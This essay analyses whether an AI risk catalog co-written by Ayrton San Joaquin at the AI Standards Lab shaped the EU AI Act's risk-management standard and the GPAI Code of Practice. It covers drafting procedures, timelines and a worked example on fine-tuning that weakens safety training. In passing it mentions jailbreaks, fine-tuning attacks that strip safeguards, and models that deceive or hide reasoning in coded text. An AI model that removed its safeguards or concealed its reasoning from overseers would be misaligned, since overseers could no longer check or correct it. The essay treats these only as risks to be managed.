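# Ayrton San Joaquin's AI risk catalog as material for EU AI Act standards and the Code of Practice

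## The catalog, its authors and the two EU documents it was written for

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* catalogs ways general-purpose artificial intelligence can lead to harm and methods for reducing the risk. Rokas Gipiškis and Ayrton San Joaquin, its joint first authors, published it with four colleagues at the AI Standards Lab on 30 October 2024. The six wrote the entries for others to paste into official documents, and put the text in the public domain to make copying easier. The obvious places to use it were two documents then being prepared to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. One is a European standard on AI risk management, which the committee JTC 21 is still drafting. The other is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025.

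Each entry in the catalog describes either a risk source or a risk management measure. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others, so it comes before any harm in the causal chain. A risk management measure is designed to lower risk, alone or with other measures. For example, training data that an attacker has tampered with would be a risk source, and screening the data before training would be a measure.

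The authors stated openly what they hoped for, but that does not show whether any drafter used their text. Similarities between two lists of AI risks cannot show it either, because people who write such lists draw on much the same research.

### The AI Standards Lab

Koen Holtman, a standards expert and one of the six authors, led the Lab's pilot in March 2023 at the AI Safety Camp, where volunteers try out AI safety projects. Ariel Gil, also an author, co-founded the Lab that year and has since moved to an advisory and board role. Gil's personal website describes the Lab as a 501(c)(3), an American tax-exempt charity, with more than $1 million in funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, lists $200,000 for work on standards and risk management frameworks in its notice *AI Standards Lab*.

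In December 2023 the Lab advertised for two or three research analysts to help JTC 21 write safety standards faster (Holtman, 2023, *Open positions*). The analysts would turn published safety research into "risk checklists" in the language of standards, with a focus on the most advanced AI systems. The advertisement did not mention a code of practice because negotiators added codes of practice to the Act's rules on general-purpose models only in the closing talks, apparently after an informal paper of November 2023. When the Lab made its plans, a European standard was the established way to get technical detail into EU law.

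Volunteers can also join by filling in a contact form. They work remotely and organise their own collaboration, and the Lab offers them both public and confidential work. Some work is confidential because JTC 21's experts may not reveal ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts, as Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) explain in an online overview of standard setting under the Act. The catalog is part of the Lab's public work, but anything the Lab's members submitted inside the committee would become public only if it appeared in a published draft. The lack of public evidence that the catalog was used is therefore weaker evidence that it wasn't than it would be in an open process.

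### San Joaquin's part

San Joaquin joined the Lab as a research analyst in August 2024, according to his CV, which describes the job as "Contributing to the Codes of Practice of the EU AI Act." The CV has no entry for JTC 21. He arrived after the Lab had settled on checklists and less than three months before the catalog came out. That timing is more consistent with him helping to write the catalog, as a joint first author, than with him coming up with the idea.

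San Joaquin's other public statements add little about the EU work. His home page covers his interests in trustworthy AI, privacy and the governance of AI systems, but does not mention EU standards or the Code. A profile for his former college, *Yale-NUS alumnus contributing to AI research* (Binte Hisham, 2025), quotes him as "developing risk management standards for AI" in the EU through the Code of Practice. This uses "standards" loosely, since the Code is not a standard in EU law. The profile also reports that he presented the catalog as a poster in Paris in February 2025, at AI Safety Connect and at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and that many people told him it was useful for their policy and research work. Binte Hisham names none of them, so the remark is evidence that the catalog found interested readers, some of them in policy, but it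 does not connect the catalog to any official text.

Gil makes a stronger claim, that the Lab was "a key contributor" to the final Code. Gil does not say what the Lab contributed, and the claim is about the Lab rather than its catalog. The Lab could have influenced the Code through written comments and meetings without any drafter reading the catalog.

Before he joined the Lab, San Joaquin worked on the technical side of AI safety. He co-authored *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper on data poisoning showing that an attacker who plants corrupted examples in a model's training data can make the model leak private details from the rest of that data. Later, at a laboratory of the French research centre CNRS in Singapore, he led a team studying how to fine-tune language models efficiently, and their paper proposed a way to select the most useful part of a training set. In 2022 he also took part in the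 Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme, where he studied attacks on models and methods for detecting unusual inputs. Data poisoning and privacy leaks are standard entries in lists of AI risks, so he knew part of the catalog's subject first-hand. His CV lists no earlier work on standards or regulation. Holtman, who had taken part in JTC 21, supplied that experience.

### Why the AI Act needs other documents

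The AI Act sets out what providers must achieve and mostly leaves open how. Pouget and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which legislators require certain safety outcomes and the use of state-of-the-art methods, and technical experts specify those methods and update their specifications as the state of the art changes. Recital 121 of the Act gives standardisation a "key role" in providing technical solutions.

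Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce the risk that remains from each hazard, and the remaining risk overall, until it "is judged to be acceptable". Under Article 8(1), the provider must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The law does not specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, how to estimate what remains, or when to consult the people affected. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could answer such questions and include checklists of specific risks and hazards that a competent practitioner should know. A text like the catalog could supply such checklists. Holtman helped revise their overview in 2025, after publishing the catalog, so the suggestion comes partly from someone who had already written such a list.

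The same overview gives a reason why AI standards might contain lists where standards in other fields contain numerical limits. A food standard can set a maximum lead content in parts per million, and a laboratory can test a sample against it. High-risk AI covers too many kinds of product, with too short a history on the market, for experts to agree on such limits. They can instead write down a process for exercising judgement, with reminders of what to look for.

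A harmonised standard is a European standard that the recognised standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee called JTC 21. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies, usually without pay, and draft by consensus. The national bodies then comment and vote on the complete draft, a stage called the enquiry. After revisions they hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

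Once the standard is cited, authorities and courts presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that suspects a breach has to disprove conformity. Providers may ignore the standard and interpret the law themselves, but they then lose the presumption.

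The long procedure is itself a risk for anyone who wants to get text into a standard. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may respond to objections raised at the enquiry by leaving out very controversial material. A list of risks in an early draft can therefore be removed before publication, and confidentiality would keep outsiders from learning why.

Following the Code of Practice does not bring a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. *Article 55* of the Act still allows providers of the most capable general-purpose models to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes codes as "a central tool" for compliance and lets the Commission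 issue common rules if no adequate code is ready in time. The Code's drafting was also far more open to outsiders than that of the standards. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part, puts the number of stakeholders involved at nearly 1,000.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The two documents cover different things. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they belong to a use or product class with strict requirements, such as software that ranks job applicants. Even simple technology can be high-risk because of its use. General-purpose AI models fall under separate rules because of what they can do, regardless of how people use them.

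Providers have further duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to the legal definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, systemic risk stems from a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the products and services that others build on the model. The law presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", a phrase close to the catalog's vocabulary. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to them, while its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of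 a general-purpose model.

JTC 21's assignment, by contrast, concerns high-risk systems. The Commission asked for standards for these systems in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, prepared to align the original request with the final law, ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems.

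Article 40, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, also extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, wherever a cited standard covers their obligations. The Commission has chosen not to request such standards yet. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to test the Code in practice first, and that companies might wait until at least 2030 for legal certainty.

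The catalog suits the Code better than the standard that the Lab originally had in mind. It covers general-purpose AI, and the authors present it as a way to help identify and mitigate systemic risks. The draft standard deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from a particular AI system with an intended purpose. The catalog and the standard still overlap. The authors point out that some items apply to other kinds of AI, and many high-risk systems run on general-purpose models and can inherit their faults. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a large language model has reason to worry about poisoned training data. An entry about effects on society as a whole would be much harder to fit into guidance for that company.

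### The order of events

The dates limit what influence the catalog could have had on either document.

- **22 May 2023:** The Commission issues its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, as the European Ombudsman records. It asks for delivery by 30 April 2025.
- **Spring 2024:** JTC 21 plans a list of risk sources, harms and countermeasures for its risk management standard. The German standards body dates the start of work on that standard to 9 April, in DIN's *AI Risk Management*.
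- **30 October 2024:** The catalog appears. The authors revise it on 15 November.
- **November 2024:** The first draft of the Code of Practice appears.
- **10 July 2025:** The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, publishes the final Code, as Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) reports. The Commission and the member states' AI Board approve it shortly before the duties for general-purpose models take effect on 2 August.
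- **May 2026:** The risk management standard goes to enquiry as a draft numbered prEN 18228, under the title CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

JTC 21 planned its own list about half a year before the catalog came out, so the published catalog cannot have prompted that plan. But the Lab had been working on checklists for the committee since 2023 and could have contributed to the plan confidentially. The first draft of the Code came out weeks after the catalog at most, so its drafters had little time to use the published text. Those who wrote the final version had more than eight months.

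The standard has taken much longer. The two standards bodies missed the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures they adopted in October 2025 to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The EU then postponed the rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly so that companies would have standards to work with. The requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A companion standard on quality management passed in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The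 German standards body, DIN, scheduled public comment on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). JTC 21's experts can add or remove material between the enquiry and the formal vote.

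## How the catalog was written so that drafters could copy it

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) made the text of *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* easy to copy, but most of their choices left drafters with other work to do.

### Format and wording

Every entry, or "risk item", has a type (risk source or risk management measure), a title and a description. The description explains what the source or measure is, in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook, and sometimes gives an example. The entry on adversarial examples defines them as data designed to fool an AI model, such as a sticker on a stop sign that makes an autonomous vehicle read the sign as a signal to accelerate.

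A drafter can copy such an entry without reading the ones around it, but this causes some repetition. For example, the authors explain in a general entry on deceptive behaviour that an AI system may mislead people because it has learned an inaccurate model of the world, then give that explanation its own entry. The format also has no field linking a source to the measures that address it, so readers have to find the matching measures themselves, sometimes several sections away.

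The descriptions are meant to explain what each measure is without saying when to use it, although the authors accept that regulation has to address both. Committee members who disagree about requiring red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can still agree on a description of it. The same description can also be used under laws outside the EU.

The authors do not always follow this rule. They advise using pop-up warnings only where the benefit outweighs the distraction, and they write that an aircraft whose landing gear depends on AI "must" have a mechanical or hydraulic backup. A drafter who wanted neutral text would have to edit those entries.

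A bigger problem is that a description alone cannot serve as a standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC, calls, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods of assessing compliance. An entry that explains what data cleaning is gives an auditor nothing to check. The drafter still has to specify who must clean which data, how thoroughly, and what evidence to keep.

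### Definitions, omissions and the licence

The authors chose their terms to fit the AI Act. Like the Act, they define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This helps drafters because the European Commission requires the same definition in the risk management standard and forbids harmonised standards from contradicting any definition in the Act. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the drafters must note the difference in the foreword and in Annex Z, which links the standard's clauses to the law.

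Other parts of the catalog match the EU texts less closely. The authors' short definition of systemic risk mentions threats to society and harms that spread along the value chain, but leaves out the Act's condition that the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They also note that some international standards use "hazard" instead of their term, "risk source", and say they have no strong opinion on the choice. The European draft uses "hazard", so its drafters would have to replace "risk source" throughout any text they copied.

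The authors mostly left out measures already covered by four international standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 on managing AI and its risks, and 27001 and 27002 on information security. This keeps the catalog shorter and avoids repeating text that committees already have, but anyone who copied only the catalog would miss many routine security controls. European drafters cannot assume that the international standards will fill this gap, because the Commission accepts them as a basis for harmonised standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

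The catalog labels some measures "Experimental". The literature often shows that these methods have an effect, but their inventors say that little is known about the drawbacks or that the methods are still at the research stage. Drafters can tell from the label that the measures are not all equally ready for use. The label also makes these measures harder to place in a standard, as the fine-tuning example below illustrates.

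Gipiškis and colleagues placed Sections 3 to 10 of the paper in the public domain under CC0, a Creative Commons declaration, so anyone may copy or change that text without giving credit. They also avoided copying significant passages from their sources, so that third-party copyright would not restrict reuse. The rest of the paper, including the definitions in Section 2 and the taxonomy in Appendix D, is under CC BY 4.0, which requires credit.

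The public-domain release also makes the catalog's influence harder to trace, because a drafter may lawfully take an entry, reword it and credit nobody.

### Where the items fit in safety engineering

The authors wrote the catalog's items to support a process, shown in a diagram, that begins with a trained general-purpose model and ends with a decision on whether to release it. In between, the provider's engineers evaluate the risks, choose measures to reduce them, and evaluate again. They may have to modify the model itself. The authors say this work should continue after release, but the diagram omits that stage, as well as design and training. Many of the catalog's items concern these omitted stages, such as those on collecting data and monitoring a deployed model.

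Letters mark the steps in the diagram:

- **Step B** is the identification of risk sources, and the catalog's risk sources support it.
- **Steps C and G** draw on the risk management measures. The text adds step H, whose flow varies with the provider's monitoring strategy, but the diagram's caption does not list it among the steps that the paper supports.
- **Step F** requires both moral and technical judgement, and the authors call it arguably the most difficult. They say that the moral part should not be left to the provider's engineers or managers alone, and that it should involve finding out what society as a whole considers acceptable.

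In older fields of engineering, step F can be as easy as looking up a threshold in an approved standard. The authors see no such shortcut for general-purpose AI and do not cover the subject in their paper. The catalog therefore does not help decide when the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the question Article 9 leaves most open.

The main danger in step B is that engineers overlook something, so the authors recommend using more than one method to prevent this. A provider can hire specialists who know the literature and past incidents, and it can go through checklists. The authors designed the list of risk sources to serve as such a checklist, but they warn that it is not exhaustive and that lists derived from it may not be either.

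That warning matters more once a list appears in an official document. A provider that has gone through every entry in a harmonised standard may feel entitled to stop looking, especially since following the standard brings a presumption of conformity. The warning is in Section 3, which is in the public domain, so drafters can copy it along with the list.

### What the catalog contains

The catalog has 192 items. Going by the authors' own labels, 109 are risk sources and 83 are measures, 15 of them experimental.

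| Section of the paper | Risk sources | Measures without the label | Experimental measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Model development | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 5. Model evaluations | 26 | 21 | 6 |
| 6. Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Agency | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 8. Deployment | 1 | 24 | 2 |
| 9. Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10. Impacts of AI | 38 | 8 | 1 |
| **Total** | **109** | **68** | **15** |

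At least one label looks like a mistake. "Release strategy disagreement between developers" is labeled a measure, but it describes a risk source, since one developer can defeat the caution of the others by releasing an equally capable model without restrictions.

The sections differ greatly in their balance of risk sources and measures. Section 6, on attacks such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training), lists twelve sources and no measures. Defences against such attacks appear in other sections, including adversarial training in Section 4 and the filtering of inputs and outputs in Section 9. Section 8 has more measures than sources, partly because eleven of its measures are general techniques for assessing risk or preparing to do so. They include fishbone diagrams, which trace the possible causes of an event, and risk matrices, which score events by likelihood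 and severity. These count as measures because the catalog's definition covers identifying risks as well as reducing them.

In a poster about the catalog, Gipiškis and colleagues report a "general lack" of measures for risk sources in model evaluation. Section 5 has 27 measures for 26 sources, but many of the measures are ways to evaluate a model, such as benchmarking, and do not correct an evaluation that has gone wrong.

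The shortage is also uneven. The authors list five measures against contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its scores. They offer much less for cases where a model's output is too difficult for human evaluators to judge. The closest measures are using another AI model as the evaluator and having two models debate the answer, and the catalog labels both as experimental. It also lists some problems with AI evaluators as risk sources, including their tendency to favor their own output. The authors worry that a provider relying on current techniques may wrongly conclude that it has dealt with the risk.

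### A worked example: fine-tuning that weakens safety

One of the risk sources in Section 4 is "Degrading safety training due to benign fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. According to the entry, when a downstream provider fine-tunes a model, the model can become more likely to produce harmful outputs, even if the new data are harmless and commonly used. For instance, a company could fine-tune a model on its customer-service records, and the model could then refuse fewer dangerous requests.

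The next entry is the experimental measure "Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models". Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so before release the developer trains in safeguards meant to survive such changes.

The measure only partly addresses the source. It applies to open-weight models, but companies also fine-tune closed models through the original provider's services. It also especially targets people who deliberately try to remove safety restrictions, which the company in the example was not trying to do. Safeguards that can withstand a determined attacker might well withstand an accident too, but the entry offers no evidence of this.

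The evidence on deliberate attacks is mixed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the research behind the entry, tested safeguards for dangerous knowledge against 26 different fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, by default with 500 training steps. Most of the attacks removed the older safeguards used for comparison. The researchers' own method did better, and they concluded that progress is possible. However, the method's protection varied when attackers adjusted only a small share of the parameters or used learning rates unlike those in its training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treated accidental and malicious tampering as separate threats and found that current defences, including the one the catalog cites, largely fail.

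Other entries in the catalog fit the source better. Section 8 describes encouraging downstream providers to evaluate a model for failures specific to their own use, a measure that is not labeled experimental and could catch the damage before customers see it. Section 5 describes an experimental measure, red teaming that tests whether an open-weight model's safety training survives hostile or innocent fine-tuning. Both would detect the problem without preventing it, and a drafter who read only the entries on fine-tuning would find neither.

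Under the EU's definition of the state of the art, a source of risk is much easier to put into a standard than a safeguard. In its 2023 request, the Commission defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and "accepted as good practice in technology". It added that the term does not necessarily imply the "latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". The authors quote this passage, and the Commission repeated it in its 2025 request.

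To include the risk source, a committee only has to agree that the problem is real and well enough known. The authors believe that knowledge of all the catalog's risk sources belongs to the state of the art. To require the safeguard, the committee would have to agree that it is good practice, even though the authors call it experimental. The definition does not forbid experimental methods outright, so a committee could still mention the safeguard as one option among several, but making it a requirement would be very hard to defend.

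The authors' claim about risk sources is rather generous. The Commission's definition concerns accepted practice in products, processes and services, and they extend it to knowledge of what can go wrong. They also make the claim for every source, although the evidence varies. The stop-sign attack had a published demonstration, but for models that hide their reasoning in coded text, they write only that this tendency "might naturally emerge". A drafter would have to check each source separately.

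A standard could therefore require a provider to consider the effects of benign fine-tuning even if the standard includes no accepted way to prevent them. The provider would have to test the model after fine-tuning, restrict who may fine-tune it, or justify the remaining risk.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves more room for experimental measures. In its safety and security chapter, signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" and that the chapter should encourage them to advance it. A developer working on better tamper-resistant safeguards would be doing what the Code encourages, even if no standard could yet require that work.

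### The taxonomy in Appendix D

The authors say that the catalog's section headings are only an aid to searching, though the headings look like a classification of AI risks. The categories overlap, so some items could go in several. The headings also follow different principles. "Deployment" is a stage in a model's life, "Cybersecurity" is a field of work, and "Impacts of AI" is about consequences.

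Appendix D separately proposes one taxonomy for harms and a set of dimensions for describing risk sources. The main idea is to keep causes apart from effects, which the authors think existing schemes such as the AI Risk Repository do not do cleanly.

The taxonomy of harms has two main branches. Direct harms result from the outputs of AI or the actions of AI agents, and the authors divide them into four groups:

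- **System and operational harms**, such as cyberattacks and failures in financial markets or critical infrastructure.
- **Content safety harms**, where the content itself is harmful, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons.
- **Societal harms**, such as political misuse, fraud and manipulation.
- **Legal and rights-related harms**, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and crime.

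The other branch, negative externalities, covers harms that do not come directly from AI outputs. These include the exploitation of natural resources and labour to make the hardware, harms from the energy needed to run it, social inequality, and conflict between states.

The authors propose five dimensions for classifying risk sources. They intend the values within each dimension to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. They do not apply the scheme to their own 192 items. The last column below shows one way to classify the fine-tuning example.

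| Dimension | Values | Benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, malicious | Unintentional |
| Entity | Human, AI, combination of both | Human, since a developer triggers it |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure | Unclear |
| Technical attributes | AI capabilities (inherent or extrinsic), AI inadequacy (with subtypes for data or reward signals and for training performance) | Inadequacy, because the safety training is not robust |
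| Stage of emergence | Pre-deployment, post-deployment | Depends on whose deployment |

The third dimension comes from Normal Accident Theory, which studies accidents that no single broken part or operator's error can explain. It separates isolated failures, where the harm matches the fault that caused it, from system failures, where the harm doesn't match the fault or arises from interactions between parts. The catalog's example of a system failure is the flash crash of 2010, when several trading programs that each worked as intended helped cause a brief collapse in share prices. The fine-tuning case could be a system failure, because the first provider's safety training and the second provider's fine-tuning may each have worked as planned. It could also be an isolated failure, because the harm is what one would expect from a model with weaker safety training.

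The last dimension has a similar problem, because a choice between "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment" does not work well when several companies handle a model in turn. When the damage occurs, the first provider has already released its model, but the company that fine-tunes it has not yet released anything. The values for intent also overlap, since malicious acts are intentional.

Despite these faults, the scheme can help a drafter. When the source is classified as unintentional, the drafter can see that a measure aimed mainly at people who remove safeguards on purpose is a poor match. The authors hoped for this kind of benefit and wrote that the dimensions make it easier to find suitable measures. The harm taxonomy helps less here, because the same weakened model could produce hate speech in one product and help a fraudster in another.

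Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise a long list of risk sources, and that its completeness matters more than its organisation. This is a sensible view for a provider's engineers in step B, because a missing entry may cause them to overlook a danger, which is worse than losing some time finding a badly placed one.

Drafters also have to choose which risks to cover. The Commission wants standards to focus primarily on the specific hazards of high-risk AI systems, to be proportionate, and to take account of the costs for smaller companies. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories compile a list of risks that could be systemic, analyse their nature and sources, and then identify the ones that their model poses. They must also address certain risks that the Code specifies in advance. A complete catalog is most useful for compiling the initial list.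 For the analysis that follows, organisation matters more than the authors allow, and near-duplicates get in the way. A drafter would probably merge the catalog's separate entries for disinformation at scale, personalised disinformation and political influence campaigns.

A better taxonomy still would not rank the entries, because none of the five dimensions measures how likely or severe a harm is. The authors state that they do not consider all the risks equally important, and they leave the analysis to people who know the particular situation. A committee with room for twenty entries could learn from the catalog that tamper-resistant safeguards are experimental, but would have to decide for itself whether benign fine-tuning should take priority over data poisoning.

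## From a planned risk list to an annex of examples in the European standard

The catalog could reach the European standard only through JTC 21's experts, because only they can put text into the committee's drafts. In spring 2024 they planned to attach a list of risks and countermeasures to their risk management standard, and the catalog's entries would have suited that list well. By May 2026 the draft had a five-page annex of examples instead, and the list had become a separate project.

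### How outside text reaches the committee

The experts are not allowed to disclose working drafts, so outsiders follow the work mainly through the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) and its later issues. ETUC runs the newsletter's secretariat, and a JTC 21 task group reviews the contents. Most projects get only a few lines, and the newsletter is not an official statement of the committee's position.

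The working group WG 2 writes the risk management standard. National standards bodies can send experts, and so can organisations with a formal link to the committee, such as the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Anyone else has to join a national delegation, as people from the non-profit SaferAI did, or find an expert who will submit their text. According to ETUC, the whole committee had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025.

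Koen Holtman, the catalog's co-author, made the second option easier. In May 2024 ETUC reported that he had written a style guide for newcomers who wanted to contribute to the planned list of risks. It explained how to write an entry that an expert could usefully submit, and gave tips on standards jargon. Holtman designed the guide so that experts could share it freely outside the committee, even though the drafts were confidential. A group of outsiders could then write entries together and pass them to an expert to submit.

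The AI Standards Lab was well placed to work this way because it had analysts and volunteers outside the committee, and Holtman knew the committee from the inside. The catalog's short, self-contained descriptions are also the kind of text such a guide would probably encourage. But ETUC describes what the guide was for, and does not report that Holtman or anyone else submitted the Lab's entries.

According to the same issue, WG 2's experts were already using another source to help fill the list: PLOT4ai, a "practical library of threats" designed by Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer in the Netherlands. They also expected to draw on existing international standards, including those on risk management for medical devices.

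ETUC sometimes names outside contributors, as in September 2024, when it mentioned papers by ANEC on the life cycle of products and by Equinet on human oversight. Its reports on WG 2 in ten issues between March 2024 and February 2026 mention neither the catalog nor the Lab. This is only weak evidence that neither was involved, because the reports are short and name few contributors.

### The plan for a list of risks and countermeasures

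JTC 21 decided early on that it could not simply adopt an international standard. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, was older than the final AI Act and did not cover all its requirements. ETUC reported in March 2024 that the committee therefore planned a "home-grown" standard to fill the gaps.

The British standards body, BSI, published the proposal for this standard, *NWIP AI Risk Management* (NWIP is short for "new work item proposal"). Under the proposal, the standard would include "check lists for AI risk management" (CLAIRM), a catalogue of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures. Together with existing standards, these lists would give a non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art when the standard was written.

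CLAIRM's legal purpose was to help providers take account of the state of the art, as Article 8 requires. At a one-day meeting in Berlin in April 2024, WG 2 came close to agreeing on a table of contents for the standard. The body would hold the requirements, and an annex provisionally called "Risk Catalogue" would describe the state of the art in more detail. A provider could have used the annex to check whether it had missed a well-known risk or a well-known way to reduce one.

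The proposal and the catalog share their two main terms, "risk sources" and "risk management measures". BSI's text gives the second in brackets to explain "countermeasures", and Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues put both in their title. They may have chosen the terms to fit the committee's plan, since the proposal came first, or both texts may go back to the Lab's earlier checklists. Either way, the match suggests that they wrote the catalog with something like CLAIRM in mind, but it doesn't show whether the committee used it.

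JTC 21 began with a separate checklist and then folded it into a larger standard, prEN 18228. In September 2024 the committee published its internal dashboard, a table of all its projects. The dashboard shows that "AI Risk Management" (JT021024) superseded an earlier project, "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management" (JT021009). DIN, the German standards body, links JT021024 to prEN 18228.

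### Why the list left the standard

By September 2024, WG 2 had set up three groups to work on terminology, on when a risk is acceptable, and on how the standard would fit with existing risk management frameworks. ETUC reported no group for the list of risks.

In December 2024 ETUC reported that the deadline for submitting the draft to the enquiry had already slipped to August 2025, and that the Commission had urged the committee to work faster. Renaud di Francesco, who chaired the task group responsible for the standard, died suddenly at the end of that year. ETUC described him as an effective leader with a gift for finding compromises, but did not say whether his death delayed the draft.

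The list was still part of the work in mid-2025. After the committee's plenary meeting in May, ETUC reported that a complete committee draft had gone to a ballot and that WG 2 was concentrating on the links between standards and on "the catalogue of risks". The Lab had published its catalog more than six months earlier. Mid-2025 was the drafters' best opportunity to use it, since they were working on a similar list and the text was free to copy.

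National bodies and other participants submitted more than 1,300 comments on the committee draft. In September 2025, ETUC reported that the catalogue of risks would be a separate document instead of an annex. ETUC explained in December that earlier contributions to the catalogue "had been set aside in order to expedite the development" of the standard. WG 2 planned to take them up again in a "Risk Catalogue project" in 2026.

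So the only stated reason is time. ETUC reports no dispute about the list's contents and no decision that such a list was unsuitable. There may have been unpublicized objections, but the plan to return to the same contributions suggests that WG 2 still valued them.

The Commission told the November 2025 plenary that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay to the AI standards. The Lab had set out in 2023 to relieve this kind of shortage by writing text in advance. Ready-made text saves experts from writing it themselves, but they still have to read, debate and agree on it. In late 2025 WG 2 was also working through more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had dealt with comments. A list of nearly 200 new entries, however well written, would have added to that work.

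Another decision may have held up the separate list. On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. According to ETUC, a working group can start such a project only after it has dealt with the enquiry comments on its requested standards. It is unclear whether the board counts the risk list as one of these projects.

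By July 2026, the list was under development again. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, includes "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management" among the documents JTC 21 is developing, next to prEN 18228. It has the same title as the project superseded in 2024. The entry has no document number yet and is described as a technical report, a type of document that provides information but contains no requirements. A technical report cannot become a harmonised standard, so following it would not give a presumption of conformity.

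The loss of legal weight is smaller than it might seem, because the planned annex would also have been informational. The bigger loss is in readership. Every provider that uses the standard will have its annexes, but people have to know about a separate report and look for it.

### What the 2026 draft contains

Annex A of CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft is called "Examples of hazards and related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms". It takes up pages 53 to 57 of the 71-page document and is marked as informative, so it contains no requirements.

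| | CLAIRM as planned | The catalog | Annex A, going by its title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of harm | Risk sources | 109 risk sources | Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations |
| Harms | Included | A separate taxonomy in Appendix D | Included |
| Countermeasures | Included | 83 risk management measures | Not mentioned |
| Purpose | Non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art | Text for standards and codes | Examples |

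Five pages could not hold 192 entries like the catalog's, most of which need at least a paragraph. The annex could include a small selection of risks, probably shortened. The title does not mention countermeasures, which suggests that the 83 measures do not belong there, although an example might mention one in passing.

The annexes changed substantially in the last months of drafting. A related draft from October 2025 cites Annex F of the risk management standard as the annex on fundamental rights, but by May 2026 that subject was in Annex C. According to ETUC, WG 2 was reviewing the annexes in December 2025. Annex A may therefore be what remained of the Risk Catalogue, or the drafters may have written it from scratch to illustrate the standard's terms.

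#### From risk sources to hazards

The drafters replaced both terms that the proposal and the catalog shared. "Risk management measures" became "risk control measures", and several linked terms replaced "risk sources". CEN-CENELEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one or more hazards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Interference counts even if it causes no material loss, as when someone only reads another person's private information without consent.

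A hazard is close to what the catalog calls a risk source, but a drafter would have to do more than change the word. According to its title, Annex A gives examples of the whole chain, and a catalog entry usually supplies only the beginning. The entry on harmless fine-tuning, for instance, covers how further training can weaken a model's safety training. To turn it into an example for a high-risk system, a drafter would have to write most of the example, adding that a company fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants, that the model starts to favour men, that the company uses it on real applications, and that women lose a fair chance at the job.

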